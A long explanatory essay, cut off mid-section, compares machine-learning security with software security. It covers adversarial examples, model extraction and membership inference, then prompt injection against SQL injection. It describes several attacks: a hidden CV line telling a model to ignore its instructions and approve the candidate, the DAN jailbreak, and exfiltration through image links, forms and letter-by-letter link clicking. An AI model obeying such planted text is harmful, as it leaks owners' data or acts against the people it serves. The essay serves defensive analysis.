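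Even replacing every parameter of a network often fails to stop an adversarial example. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and built adversarial examples against it. He then tried them on a network of the same design trained from a different random start. In 52.1 percent of cases, the new network also gave the answer the attacker wanted. This effect, which researchers call *transfer*, is like a buffer overflow surviving a complete rewrite of the program about half the time.

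Nakkiran also built examples that hardly transfer, by training ten more networks and searching for changes that fooled the target but not the other ten. These examples fooled the target 98.6 percent of the time and a freshly trained network 0.8 percent of the time. For these examples, one could reasonably place the vulnerability in the target network's parameters. Retraining would defeat the existing examples, though the attacker could build new ones against the replacement.

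The vulnerability could also plausibly lie in the training algorithm. A CERT/CC vulnerability note, VU#425163, concerns classifiers trained by gradient descent, the usual method. Standard training rewards correct answers on ordinary examples but not resistance to attack. However, the same algorithm can produce a more resistant model from different data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues showed this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They took a network already hardened by training on adversarial examples and used it to rebuild the training pictures so that the pictures contained mainly the patterns it relied on. A new network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way resisted attacks much better than one trained on the originals.

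This result is weaker evidence than it first appeared. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang et al., 2023) used a more reliable set of attacks to test networks trained on such pictures and found only limited resistance. The algorithm is probably not the whole cause, but the experiment doesn't show that it plays no part.

### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues put much of the blame on the data, or more exactly on patterns in the data that people can't see. They define a feature as any function g that turns a picture into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they sort features by two averages over the data:

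- g is *useful* if the average of y · g(x) is above zero, meaning that the feature tends to point to the right class.
- g is *robust* if the average is still above zero when an attacker makes the worst permitted small change to every picture.

A feature can be useful without being robust. A texture might distinguish cats from dogs quite reliably in ordinary photographs, yet be so faint that a tiny change reverses it. Ordinary training does not discourage a model from using such a feature, because it might improve accuracy as much as the shape of an ear does.

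To test whether networks really use features like these, Ilyas and colleagues carried out an experiment that sounds as if it should fail:

1. They trained a network on ordinary photographs.
2. They altered each training photograph slightly until the network assigned it to a different class, which they had chosen. A dog might now count as a cat, though to a person it still looked like a dog.
3. They gave the altered photograph the false label, "cat".
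4. They trained a new network from scratch on nothing but these altered, apparently mislabelled photographs.
5. They tested the new network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

They chose the false class at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other, which, for example, labelled every dog a cat. The fixed rule makes a harsher test, because a network that learned from visible shapes would call dogs cats and get nearly every ordinary photograph wrong. They used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in a few broad categories.

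| Training pictures | Correct on CIFAR-10 | Correct on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random false labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, false labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would be right about 10 percent of the time on CIFAR-10. Every photograph the new network was trained on would look mislabelled to a person, so the network must have learned patterns from the tiny alterations that also hold for real cats and dogs. This could also explain transfer, since two networks trained on similar photographs would probably learn the same faint patterns.

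If this account is right, "bug" is a poor word for the cause. A bug is a place where a program does something other than what its makers intended, as when OpenCV turned a valid JPEG file into the wrong pixels. A network that uses faint but predictive patterns is doing what it was trained to do, since its developers wanted accuracy and never required it to rely on patterns people can see. Removing those patterns may also reduce accuracy, whereas the bounds check in SQL Server took nothing away from legitimate users.

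There may still be a vulnerability. Under CERT/CC's definition, a vulnerability can result from a design decision, and training a model for average accuracy alone is a design decision. The title of Ilyas and colleagues' paper is a claim about what causes adversarial examples, and a security team can accept that claim and still have a problem to deal with.

### The published replies

The online journal Distill invited comments on the experiment and published them with the researchers' answers. One comment, *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), tested a less surprising explanation, that the alterations might contain faint traces of ordinary, visible features. Goh trained a simple linear model on the altered pictures, using only robust features. With random false labels, the model got 23.5 percent of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs right, so visible features explain at least part of the result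 in that version. With labels changed by a fixed rule, it got 6.81 percent right, which is worse than guessing. The 43.7 percent in the table is therefore harder to attribute to visible features than the 63.3 percent.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that the alterations weren't needed. He trained a network briefly, until it got 63.1 percent of test photographs right, and collected the 18,768 training photographs that it got wrong. He left the pictures unchanged and labelled them with the network's wrong answers. A new network trained only on these mistakes got 49.7 percent of ordinary test photographs right. Wallace explains this as *distillation*, the copying of one model into another by training on its answers. A partly trained network's mistakes contain information about what it has learned, such as an association between green backgrounds and frogs.

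Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted this description in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) but thought it supported their view. Copying a network's features would produce a useful new network only if those features were already useful for ordinary photographs.

Nakkiran's examples that don't transfer made it possible to test this reply. He repeated the experiment with them, labelling each picture with the class after the one it showed. The new network classified only 2.5 percent of ordinary photographs correctly, but 75.9 percent of its answers matched the labels when they were shifted in the same way. It had learned from the visible shapes and ignored the alterations, presumably because the alterations contained nothing worth learning. When he used ordinary adversarial examples instead, the figures were 23.7 and 40.4 percent, so even there the visible shapes had the stronger influence.

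Some adversarial examples are therefore bugs in Nakkiran's sense, quirks of one network that reflect nothing in the data. Which kind of example an attacker finds depends on how they search. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that such bugs exist and said they had never meant to deny it. They still claim that fixing all of them would leave the adversarial examples that use predictive patterns.

Li and colleagues later questioned how real non-robust features are. They trained networks on pictures containing only these features, using methods other than classification, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture or removing noise. They then compared how useful the results were for classification with the results of the same methods on ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-10, robust features kept at least 79.1 percent of the usefulness under every method, while non-robust features fell to 30.7 percent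 under the worst. They aptly compare non-robust features to a backdoor pattern, which also predicts the label in training and is otherwise meaningless, although no attacker planted the non-robust features.

Researchers have had a working exploit in adversarial examples for more than a decade but still disagree about the cause. In software, an engineer usually knows the cause of a flaw before fixing it. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that the main cause may be the way networks store information. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by letting features overlap, which works as long as few of them are active at once. An attacker can slightly activate many overlapping features so that their interference adds up. In small test networks, Gorton and Lewis found that more overlap made attacks easier and that training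 against attacks reduced the overlap. They could test only the second effect in a full-sized image network, and only indirectly. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) proposes a rival cause, that the set of inputs a network assigns to a concept has far too many dimensions.

### When the task rewards the wrong thing

The fault might also lie in the task, if accuracy and resistance to attack conflict. A small example, based on the kind of problem that Ilyas and colleagues analyse mathematically, shows how they can.

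Suppose the program has two measurements. The first averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1, so on its own it is right about 84 percent of the time. The second averages +0.01 for cats and −0.01 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.002, and on its own it is almost never wrong. An accurate program will rely heavily on the second measurement, which an attacker can reverse with a change of 0.02. A program that ignores the second measurement resists this attack but is wrong about 16 percent of the time.

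In a case like this, nobody has made an error in the code or the training, but the developer has to choose between two things that customers want. The choice may matter in medicine, where *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that such features are widespread.

In other tasks, the vulnerability comes from the training. Nakkiran demonstrated this with an easy task whose data contained no fragile pattern. He trained a network to distinguish nearly black pictures from nearly white ones, with 10 percent of the training labels wrong. On his scale, where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. His network, trained until it had memorised the wrong labels too, failed on almost all test pictures when every pixel could change by up to 0.01. A network trained for only one pass through the data resisted attack.

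*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, suggests that people may miss non-robust features because human perception is less acute than the network's. If so, an adversarial example could reflect the limits of the human observer as much as those of the network. For security, though, human judgment is usually the right standard. A sign counts as a stop sign because drivers treat it as one, so a faint pattern in its pixels cannot make it a speed-limit sign.

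### Buildings before aeroplanes

The last candidate is the deployment, the system in which the model's answer has consequences. Spring and colleagues use an argument from a 2015 talk by Allen Householder of CERT/CC. Buildings were not vulnerable to being hit by aeroplanes until aeroplanes were invented. The buildings hadn't changed, but the world around them had, and the combination could now fail in a new way. Spring and colleagues say that stickers on stop signs were likewise no threat to machine-learning systems until there were self-driving cars.

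The argument helps explain why the same network can be vulnerable in one product and harmless in another. If the network sorts someone's personal photographs and mislabels a doctored picture, the album is badly sorted. If it decides when a car brakes, a stranger may be able to cause a crash with a printed image.

Deployment also affects whether the attack works. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) tested patterns meant to fool programs that detect objects in overhead images. The patterns worked when edited into the image files but were entirely ineffective when printed and placed in the real world. Other physical attacks have worked, so this failure doesn't show that cameras are safe.

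Blaming only the deployment, however, would always excuse the supplier of a fragile model, who may be the only party able to make it less fragile. Under CERT/CC's definition, a vulnerability can be a set of conditions, so there is no need to choose between blaming the model and blaming the deployment. For an adversarial example, the set would be a model that is sensitive to small changes, an attacker who can influence its input, and a system that acts on the model's output without another check. The sensitivity on its own is better called a weakness. Spring and colleagues note that MITRE already lists it as one, CWE-1039, which covers automated recognition that handles "adversarial input perturbations" badly.

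### Which policy does a wrong answer break?

A vulnerability also requires a security policy that someone can violate. A policy such as "Strangers must not run code on the database server" allows no exceptions, so a single intrusion violates it. "The model must not give wrong answers" can't be absolute in this way, because every useful model gives some wrong answers, as its owner knew when buying it.

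Spring and colleagues suggest that an acceptable error rate could serve as the policy. A spam filter might be allowed to let through 2 percent of spam. They argue that an attacker could push the system past the limit by sending inputs that would otherwise be rare, though they admit that security analysts find probabilistic policies hard to reason about.

An error rate is an average over a collection of inputs, but the attacker chooses which inputs to send. Suppose a filter checks a million ordinary spam messages and misses 1 percent of them, or 10,000. An attacker then sends 100 specially made messages, and all of them get through. The overall error rate rises from 1.00 to about 1.01 percent. This is still well under the limit, so the filter complies with its policy even though this attacker succeeds every time.

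No imperfect model could comply with a stricter policy that required a low error rate on whatever a stranger sends, because the stranger can look for the model's ordinary mistakes. If a model misclassifies 1 percent of unaltered photographs, an attacker who tries them at random will find a misclassified one after about 100 attempts on average, without using gradients, and can then send that photograph repeatedly.

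Machine-learning researchers usually take a middle course. They start with ordinary inputs and let the attacker make the worst change, δ, from a permitted set:

average over (x, y) of: max over permitted δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y)

This measures how well the model performs against an attacker who can't choose the starting photograph. It is usable as a policy only if real attackers keep to the permitted changes. Those are often defined by a limit on how much each pixel's value may change, which may not match what a real attacker can do.

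Error rates also don't measure intent, which matters to a security team. According to *Natural Jammers* (2026), non-robust features can mislead an ordinary network on unaltered photographs. The network then makes the kind of mistake an attacker might cause, and for a similar reason. A mistake that the error rate allows for is an expected part of using the model, but it looks much more like a vulnerability if an attacker can cause it at will.

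A more practical policy would apply to the whole system and specify the outcomes a stranger must not be able to cause. A building's owner might decide that nobody without a badge may open the door, whatever picture they show the camera. The model can't guarantee this, but the system can by also requiring the badge. This policy has the same form as the one for the database server, and a single unauthorised entry violates it.

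### Fooling, copying and questioning a model

Adversarial examples are only one kind of attack on a model in use. *Evasion* means any attack that gets a wrong answer by changing only the input. *Model extraction* is another name for model stealing. *Membership inference* tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. Evasion seems to belong under integrity and the other two under confidentiality, but none fits perfectly.

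In everyday security work, integrity mostly concerns unauthorised changes to data or code. Evasion changes neither, because the attacker sends a picture, as any user may, and the model processes it the same way as any other. ISO defines integrity as accuracy and completeness, which fits better because the model's answer is wrong. Taken literally, though, that definition implies that a model with a 1 percent error rate lacks integrity before anyone attacks it.

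If the cat-and-dog program reports its score, an attacker can extract its model. The attacker first sends an input with every feature at 0 to learn any constant the program adds, then sets one feature at a time to 1. Each time, the change in the score is that feature's weight. After 1,001 inputs the attacker has the whole model. Spring and colleagues cite work showing that in special cases carefully chosen inputs can also recover a neural network, to the limit of the computer's numerical precision. Extraction isn't always possible. Engstrom and colleagues mention a failed attempt to reconstruct an 18-layer network from its outputs for random inputs.

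An attacker may need surprisingly little information to make an approximate copy of a model. Wallace used a network that read handwritten digits to label photographs of clothes, so a dress might be labeled "8". A new network trained only on these mislabeled photographs read 91 percent of real digits correctly. With a copy like this, attackers can calculate adversarial examples on their own computer that may transfer to the original.

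The owner has lost something confidential, but it is hard to say when, because the user was allowed to ask every question and no single answer was secret. Unlike a database that releases a customer list to an unauthorized user, a model that answers 1,001 permitted questions has made no identifiable mistake. A rule against extraction therefore has to cover how much someone may learn from many answers together. Ordinary access controls don't measure that, because they approve or refuse one request at a time.

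Membership inference raises a different problem, because someone has to decide how much better than chance an attacker's guess must be before it counts as a leak. The attacker guesses whether a record was in the training data, which can work because models are often more confident about examples they saw in training. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was in the training data also learns the neighbour's diagnosis, even though the record itself never leaves the hospital.

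The main victim is also the patient rather than the owner of the model. In a survey that Spring and colleagues summarise, Papernot and colleagues use the term "privacy" where the CIA scheme has "confidentiality". They recommend *differential privacy*, a set of methods that limit how much any one record can change the probability of any outcome of training. Like an error rate, this is a policy stated in probabilities. But the limit applies to every record, so an attacker can't get around it by choosing an unusual one.

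## Is prompt injection the same kind of flaw as SQL injection?

The developer Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a flaw in websites that researchers first described in the 1990s and that programmers now know how to prevent. The two flaws have similar causes, as the name suggests, but nobody has found a fix for prompt injection that works as completely as the one for SQL injection.

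### A web form and a CV

SQL is the language in which programs give commands to a database. Suppose a website asks for a username and looks it up with this command:

`select * from users where username = 'anna'`

The site's program builds the command by joining three pieces of text: everything up to the first quotation mark, whatever the visitor typed, and a closing quotation mark. A visitor can type `' or '1'='1` instead of a name, which turns the command into this:

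`select * from users where username = '' or '1'='1'`

The visitor's first quotation mark ends the username early, and the database treats the rest of the input as part of the condition. Since 1 always equals 1, the condition is true for every user, so the database returns every user's record. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022), a similar input deletes the whole table.

The cure is a *parameterised query*, in which the programmer writes the command with a placeholder:

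`select * from users where username = ?`

The program sends the visitor's text separately from the query, and the text can only fill the place of the question mark. The database looks for somebody whose name is literally `' or '1'='1` and finds nobody. This works for every input, so the programmer doesn't need a list of dangerous ones, and honest visitors notice no difference.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a recruitment tool in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025. The tool joins an instruction, such as "score whether this CV meets our requirements", to the text of each CV and passes the result to a language model. One candidate adds a hidden line, perhaps in white letters on a white background, telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the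 CV for interview. A recruiter who opens the file doesn't see the line, but the model receives it and may follow it. Security people call this *indirect* prompt injection, because the candidate never uses the tool and only writes text that it later reads. Job applicants have started doing this, according to Willison's *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, a running collection of his notes.

Both programs join trusted and untrusted text into one string. The website's programmer can avoid this by using SQL's placeholder, but the recruitment tool's programmer has no such option. The tool converts the instruction and the CV into a single list of *tokens*, numbers that stand for words or parts of words, and the model computes which token is likely to come next given all the tokens so far. The instruction and the CV are both part of the model's input x. A quotation mark has a fixed meaning in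 SQL, but almost any sentence in a prompt might work as an instruction, depending on the model's parameters.

Developers have tried to mark the boundary between instructions and data inside the text. Willison's series *Prompt injection* describes a test from May 2023 in which the prompt told a model to summarise whatever stood between two rows of special characters. An attacker can get out of such a block by typing the same characters, but a program can strip those out. Willison's more troublesome attack didn't use them. He entered a sentence about owls, then a fake summary ("Owls are great!"), then a request for a poem about a panda. The model wrote the poem, apparently because the text made the summary look finished.

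When Willison coined the term "prompt injection", he hoped for a model that would accept instructions and data separately. One version of GPT-3 already had separate fields for them, but it still followed instructions placed in the data field. By April 2023 he thought that this separation, or "parameterized prompts", might be impossible with the language models of the time. Today's chat models receive markers showing whether text comes from the developer, the user or the model itself, but the markers are in the same list of tokens as the text. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that the style of a passage affects a model more than its markers do. Planted text in the style of a model's own reasoning was an effective attack. Rewording this text without changing its meaning reduced the average success rate from 61 to 10 percent.

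### What the comparison leads people to expect

David C objects to the comparison mostly because of the expectations it creates. Security staff who have worked on websites often assume that prompt injection is conceptually the same as SQL injection, and may then trust a product that claims to stop it. The available methods include detecting suspicious text, training models to prioritise the developer's instructions, and marking which part of a prompt is data. All of them try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has none. David C therefore sees a good chance that nobody will ever stop prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries stop SQL injection.

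SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. It took a decade of breaches to make defaults safer. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their applications.

A defence that usually works is much less useful against an attacker than against an accident. *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (Willison, 2022) points out that if a protection against SQL injection worked in 99 percent of cases, somebody would eventually find an attack that got through. As Willison recounts, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published prompt injection and jailbreak defences against attackers who could keep adjusting their prompts. Most of the defences had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks, but most failed more than 90 percent of the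 time in these tests. Spotlighting, a method of marking untrusted text, let through 28 percent of fixed attacks and 99 percent of adaptive ones.

Newer models resist prompt injection much better. In a public challenge that Willison covered in June 2026, people made 6,000 attempts to get an email assistant running Claude Opus 4.6 to leak a secret, and all failed. Anthropic also hired Trajectory Labs to attack its programming tool, Claude Code, with planted text. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Anthropic models running with the tool's automatic safety check.

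These are good results, but a parameterised query gives a different kind of assurance. Even if every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a true rate of 0.1 percent would produce 720 failures in a row about half the time. Real attackers can also choose an approach that the testers didn't think of. A parameterised query's protection follows from how the database handles the command, so nobody needs to estimate a rate.

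### The confused deputy

David C would rather describe a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates this old security idea with a "nearly true" story about a compiler, a program that translates source code, on a computer that many customers shared. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operating system allowed it to write to any file there. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user wasn't allowed to change that file, but the compiler was, so it overwrote the bills with the debugging output.

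A deputy in this sense is a program that uses its own powers on somebody else's behalf. The compiler had its own permissions and also acted for the user, but nothing tied a particular file to one set of permissions or the other. The fix is for the user's side to supply the permission along with the file. In one version, described in UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy*, the program that starts the compiler first opens the debugging file with its own limited rights, then passes the open file to the compiler. A user without permission to write to the billing file can't open it, and so can't pass it to the compiler.

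In the recruitment tool, the model is the deputy. It has the recruiter's power to shortlist people, and the candidate gets it to use that power for him. Hardy's problem could be fixed because the operating system could attach a permission to a file. Nobody can reliably attach one to a sentence in a prompt, which is why David C adds the word "inherently". A developer should assume that the deputy will sometimes be confused and plan for the consequences.

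In practice, this means using ordinary software, which follows fixed rules, to limit what the model can do, instead of relying on keeping hostile text away from it. David C recommends a principle from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that while a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email should have only the tools its owner would give to a stranger. Marking untrusted text is still worthwhile because it makes attacks harder, but blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" does little because an attacker can reword them endlessly. Logs of failed tool calls may reveal an attacker who is still refining an attack. If the remaining risk is too high, David C advises that a language model may be the wrong technology for the job.

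The privilege principle would only partly protect the recruitment tool. While it reads a CV, the tool should not be able to send emails or open other candidates' files. But it has to read the CV to score it, so a candidate could still use the text to influence his own score, which he has no right to set. The recruiter can limit the harm by having a person read every CV that the tool approves.

### How the weakness list classifies it

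MITRE's list of weaknesses treats prompt injection more like SQL injection. MITRE published its entry, CWE-1427, in November 2024, and CIRCL's copy, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, classifies the weakness under command injection (CWE-77). In command injection, a program builds a command from outside text without neutralising the parts that would change the command's meaning. CWE-1427 similarly attributes the flaw to how a product constructs its prompts, and it rates the effectiveness of cleaning the input as "High".

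Its main example supports that rating. An application asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE numbers that the user enters. An attacker enters a number followed by a request for a pirate poem about parrots, and gets the poem. Accepting only "CWE-" followed by digits fixes this, because such input cannot contain an instruction. A CV has no such format, and the hidden line in David C's example contains only ordinary words. The "High" rating is therefore convincing for inputs with a narrow format but doubtful for free text. According to the entry itself, a model often cannot distinguish malicious language from other text.

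In another example, a joke-telling bot has a secret token in its instructions and reveals it when asked. CWE-1427 first proposes telling the bot to refuse, then suggests keeping the secret out of the prompt as a better solution.

According to the entry's notes, a different CWE number might fit better when the problem is a jailbreak, or when the text comes from a third party that the product shouldn't have trusted, as may happen in indirect prompt injection. So the recruitment tool may not belong under CWE-1427, even though it is the NCSC's standard example of prompt injection.

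### Vulnerability or delivery mechanism?

Security researchers also disagree about whether prompt injection is a vulnerability in the first place. In November 2025 the bug hunter Joseph Thacker argued that it usually isn't. For Thacker, in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, it is a delivery mechanism, and about 95 percent of the time the real vulnerability is whatever the application lets the model do afterwards. He imagines an assistant that summarises its owner's email. An attacker sends a message with instructions for the assistant, and the summary reaches the attacker in one of these ways:

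| How the summary gets out | What happens | Thacker's fix |
|---|---|---|
| An image | The assistant adds a picture whose web address contains the summary, and the owner's browser sends the address when it loads the picture | Load pictures only from trusted sites, or ask the owner first |
| An email | The assistant sends the summary to the attacker | Make the owner approve outgoing messages |
| A web request | The assistant visits the attacker's site with the summary in the address | Forbid web requests, ask first, or allow only addresses the owner supplied |

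The injected text is almost the same each time, but fixing one route of attack leaves the others open. Companies that pay for vulnerability reports have still rejected reports about different routes as duplicates because they all mention prompt injection. These rejections cost people who submit reports, such as Thacker, money.

Even a fix of the right kind can have a gap. The email product Superhuman loaded pictures only from approved sites, but Willison reported in January 2026 that one of these was docs.google.com, which also hosts Google Forms. An attacker's email got the assistant to submit the contents of dozens of sensitive messages to a form. Superhuman fixed this quickly.

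Thacker makes an exception for applications in which the model's judgement is the product. If an attacker writes text into security logs that makes the model reviewing them ignore a real threat, there is no tool to take away. A person could check every log entry, but then the model would be pointless. In such cases he accepts that prompt injection is itself the vulnerability. The recruitment tool seems to be another such case.

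Miessler (2025), in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, replied that a flaw is still a vulnerability even if nobody can patch it. He uses the analogy of the Pope, whose job requires him to walk among thousands of strangers. That exposure is still a vulnerability, and his guards would be foolish to leave it out of their planning. Miessler also fears that people who call prompt injection an unavoidable condition will stop looking for designs without it, such as models that accept only signed instructions. Finally, he argues that prompt injection should be treated consistently with SQL injection, which has its own CWE number and which nobody dismisses as a mere delivery route.

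The last argument is weaker than it looks. A database can keep commands and data apart when a programmer uses a parameterised query, so the vulnerability is in the website whose programmer didn't use one. The programmer of the recruitment tool had no such safe alternative. Miessler concedes in a note that the lack of parameterised queries makes prompt injection much worse than SQL injection.

Thacker's 95 percent figure is also questionable because he gives no count to support it. Even if the makers of the email assistant apply all his fixes, a planted message can still make the summary omit an urgent email or invent a payment deadline. The owner presumably has an implied policy that strangers must not control what the summary contains, and blocking pictures and web requests doesn't enforce it.

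Part of the dispute comes from using "vulnerability" for two different things. A model's failure to separate instructions from data is a weakness that many products share. A vulnerability, in CERT/CC's sense, is a set of conditions in one product that lets somebody violate a policy, such as this weakness combined with automatic image loading. The attacker's email is the exploit. On this reading, Miessler is right that the weakness belongs in any risk assessment, and Thacker is right that a report needs to name more than the weakness. They disagree less than the titles of their pieces suggest, because Miessler agrees that a paid report should demonstrate a specific attack and its effect.

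A case from GitLab, a platform for storing code and tracking work on it, shows both views in practice. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a list of CVE records under CWE-1427, includes CVE-2024-3303, a flaw that let an attacker use prompt injection to take the contents of a private issue (a bug report or task). This violates an obvious policy that only people with access may read a private issue. The attack was difficult and needed an account and some action by another user. The flaw has a severity score of 6.4. GitLab published the record in February 2025 and told customers to upgrade to version 17.6.5, 17.7.4 or 17.8.2.

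Thacker can point out that GitLab solved the problem with a software update, without waiting for a model immune to injection. Miessler can point out that GitLab named the record after the weakness, and that the leak would not have happened without it. Knowing what the update changed would help to decide between them, but GitLab restricts access to the technical reports. The update was a fix if it removed the route by which the text leaked, but a mitigation if it only reworded the instructions to the model, because a differently worded attack might still work.

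Some records describe the loss less clearly. CVE-2025-36730 concerns Windsurf, a programming tool that added file names to its prompt and could follow instructions hidden in them. The description mentions no further harm. Thacker would presumably want to know what the instructions could make Windsurf do, but the flaw still received a CVE number.

### Jailbreaks, and whose rule they break

The first well-known examples of prompt injection were harmless. On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside showed on Twitter that if he told GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French, and the sentence contained an instruction to ignore the directions above, GPT-3 would follow the sentence instead of translating it. Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" the next day and compared the attack to SQL injection. Hackaday's *What's Old Is New Again* (2022) repeated the comparison within the week. The discovery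 may be older than the name, as Cefalu, the chief executive of Preamble, says he found the flaw first.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison later complained that many people had come to use "prompt injection" to mean typing a prompt that tricks a chatbot into doing something embarrassing, which he calls jailbreaking. He uses the term only for attacks on applications that join a developer's trusted text to somebody else's untrusted text.

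"Jailbreak" has a separate history. The term may go back to Unix, where a "jail" confines a program to part of the file system, but it became popular with the iPhone, whose owners removed Apple's restrictions to install apps that Apple hadn't approved. Vice used iPhone jailbreaking to explain how users got around ChatGPT's restrictions. They told ChatGPT to play DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a model with no rules, and ChatGPT then produced slurs and conspiracy theories that it would normally refuse to write.

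The people involved differ more than the techniques do:

| Attack | Who supplies the text | Whose policy it breaks | Who is usually harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection through a web form | A visitor | The site owner's | The site owner and the people in the database |
| Hidden instructions in a CV | The candidate | The recruiter's | The recruiter and the other candidates |
| Instructions in an email to an assistant | A stranger | The assistant's owner's | The assistant's owner |
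| A translation app talked into other work | The app's user | The app developer's | The app developer, who pays for the computing |
| Jailbreak of a chatbot | The chatbot's user | The model developer's | The developer's reputation, or a third party if the answer helps with a crime |

The owner of a jailbroken iPhone and the user of a jailbroken chatbot both consent to the jailbreak. Indirect prompt injection looks more like an ordinary security problem because the owner of an email assistant has not consented to it. A jailbreak can still count as a policy violation under CERT/CC's definition, since a developer may state the rule explicitly, but the rule governs what the model may produce, not who may access whose data.

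Official lists often combine jailbreaking and prompt injection. In *51 items tagged “promptinjection”*, Willison objects that a NIST report on attacks treats jailbreaking as a kind of direct prompt injection. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that OWASP, a group that publishes lists of common security risks, and MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI do the same. The grouping has some basis, since the same wording tricks can serve both purposes. But the distinction matters to someone buying a filter. One trained on jailbreaks might catch a request for a napalm recipe but miss "search my email for the latest sales figures" followed by a stranger's address to send them to, because that request is harmless unless it comes from the wrong person.

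### Restoring the boundary outside the model

If a model can't separate instructions from data, a developer can build the separation into the software around it. David C names work by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich (2025) as one of the first major publications on this approach. Broadly, one model sees only the owner's request and writes a plan, such as "find Bob's last email, take the address from it, send the document there". A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the address. An ordinary program carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every action against fixed rules.

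This is the closest equivalent to a parameterised query for language models. The plan corresponds to the command and the email to the visitor's text, so a planted sentence can't add a step that forwards the sales figures. It can still supply a false address, just as a visitor can type somebody else's username, and the fixed rules have to block the false address. For the recruitment tool, the plan would be to read a CV, score it and record the score. The hidden line couldn't add a step, but it could still raise the score.

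A simpler approach is to limit the capabilities combined in one system. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which Willison recommends with some reservations, lists three properties of an AI agent: processing untrusted input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. Under the rule, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of these in a session. Willison objected when Meta labelled every pair "safe", because an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do damage even without access to private data. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

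OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, restricts outgoing network requests that could carry data to an attacker. OpenAI says the mode doesn't keep injected instructions out of the content ChatGPT reads, and that these instructions may still make an answer wrong. In the first section's terms, the mode mitigates the weakness by trying to block one way it does harm.

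Rules of this kind can also contain mistakes. Anthropic allowed its Claude chatbot to open only web addresses that the user had typed or that a search had returned, which should have stopped an attacker from getting Claude to put private data into an address. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul got around this. Claude could also follow links on pages it had already opened, so Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and a message asking Claude to spell out the user's name by clicking. He obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then removed Claude's ability to follow such links. The flaw was an exception in a written rule, and Anthropic could fix it without retraining the model.

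## Do testing terms such as "fuzzing", "coverage" and "red teaming" mean the same in both fields?

The purpose of a security test is to find a working attack, and one such attack was enough to make Anthropic change what Claude could do with links. In machine learning, a test usually measures a model's average performance, so a model can pass it and still fail a security test.

### Passing on average

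Developers usually test a model by dividing their labelled data at random, training on one part and measuring accuracy on the rest, called *held-out* data. The score estimates how well the model will do on more inputs of the same kind. A security tester instead searches for an input that breaks a rule, and doesn't care how many harmless inputs the search tries first.

Like the spam filter's error rate in the earlier example, this score hardly changes even if an attacker succeeds every time. If a classifier gets 9,990 of 10,000 held-out pictures right, it scores 99.9 percent, and adding one picture that it always gets wrong leaves the rounded score unchanged. That may be good enough for ordinary users, who aren't looking for the bad picture, but the owner can learn very little from the score about how the classifier will do against someone who sends only that picture.

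The same thing can happen in ordinary software. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) describes a program with a bug that appears only when the input is the hexadecimal number 0xdeadbeef. If the program accepts any 32-bit number, it has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, and a million random tests have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of including the bad one. The program would almost certainly score 100 percent on those tests, but anyone who knows the number can trigger the bug at will.

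One weakness of a security test is that an unsuccessful search doesn't produce a score. If a model makes no mistakes on 10,000 randomly chosen pictures, its error rate on such pictures is below about 0.03 percent, with 95 percent confidence. But a tester who spends a week looking for a picture the model gets wrong and finds none may have used the wrong method, or there may be no such picture.

### How a fuzzer searches

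Software testers rarely search blindly. Odena and Goodfellow (2018), in *TensorFuzz*, describe the method behind popular tools such as AFL and libFuzzer, *coverage-guided fuzzing*, which works roughly like this:

1. The fuzzer starts with a few valid inputs.
2. It picks one and changes it at random.
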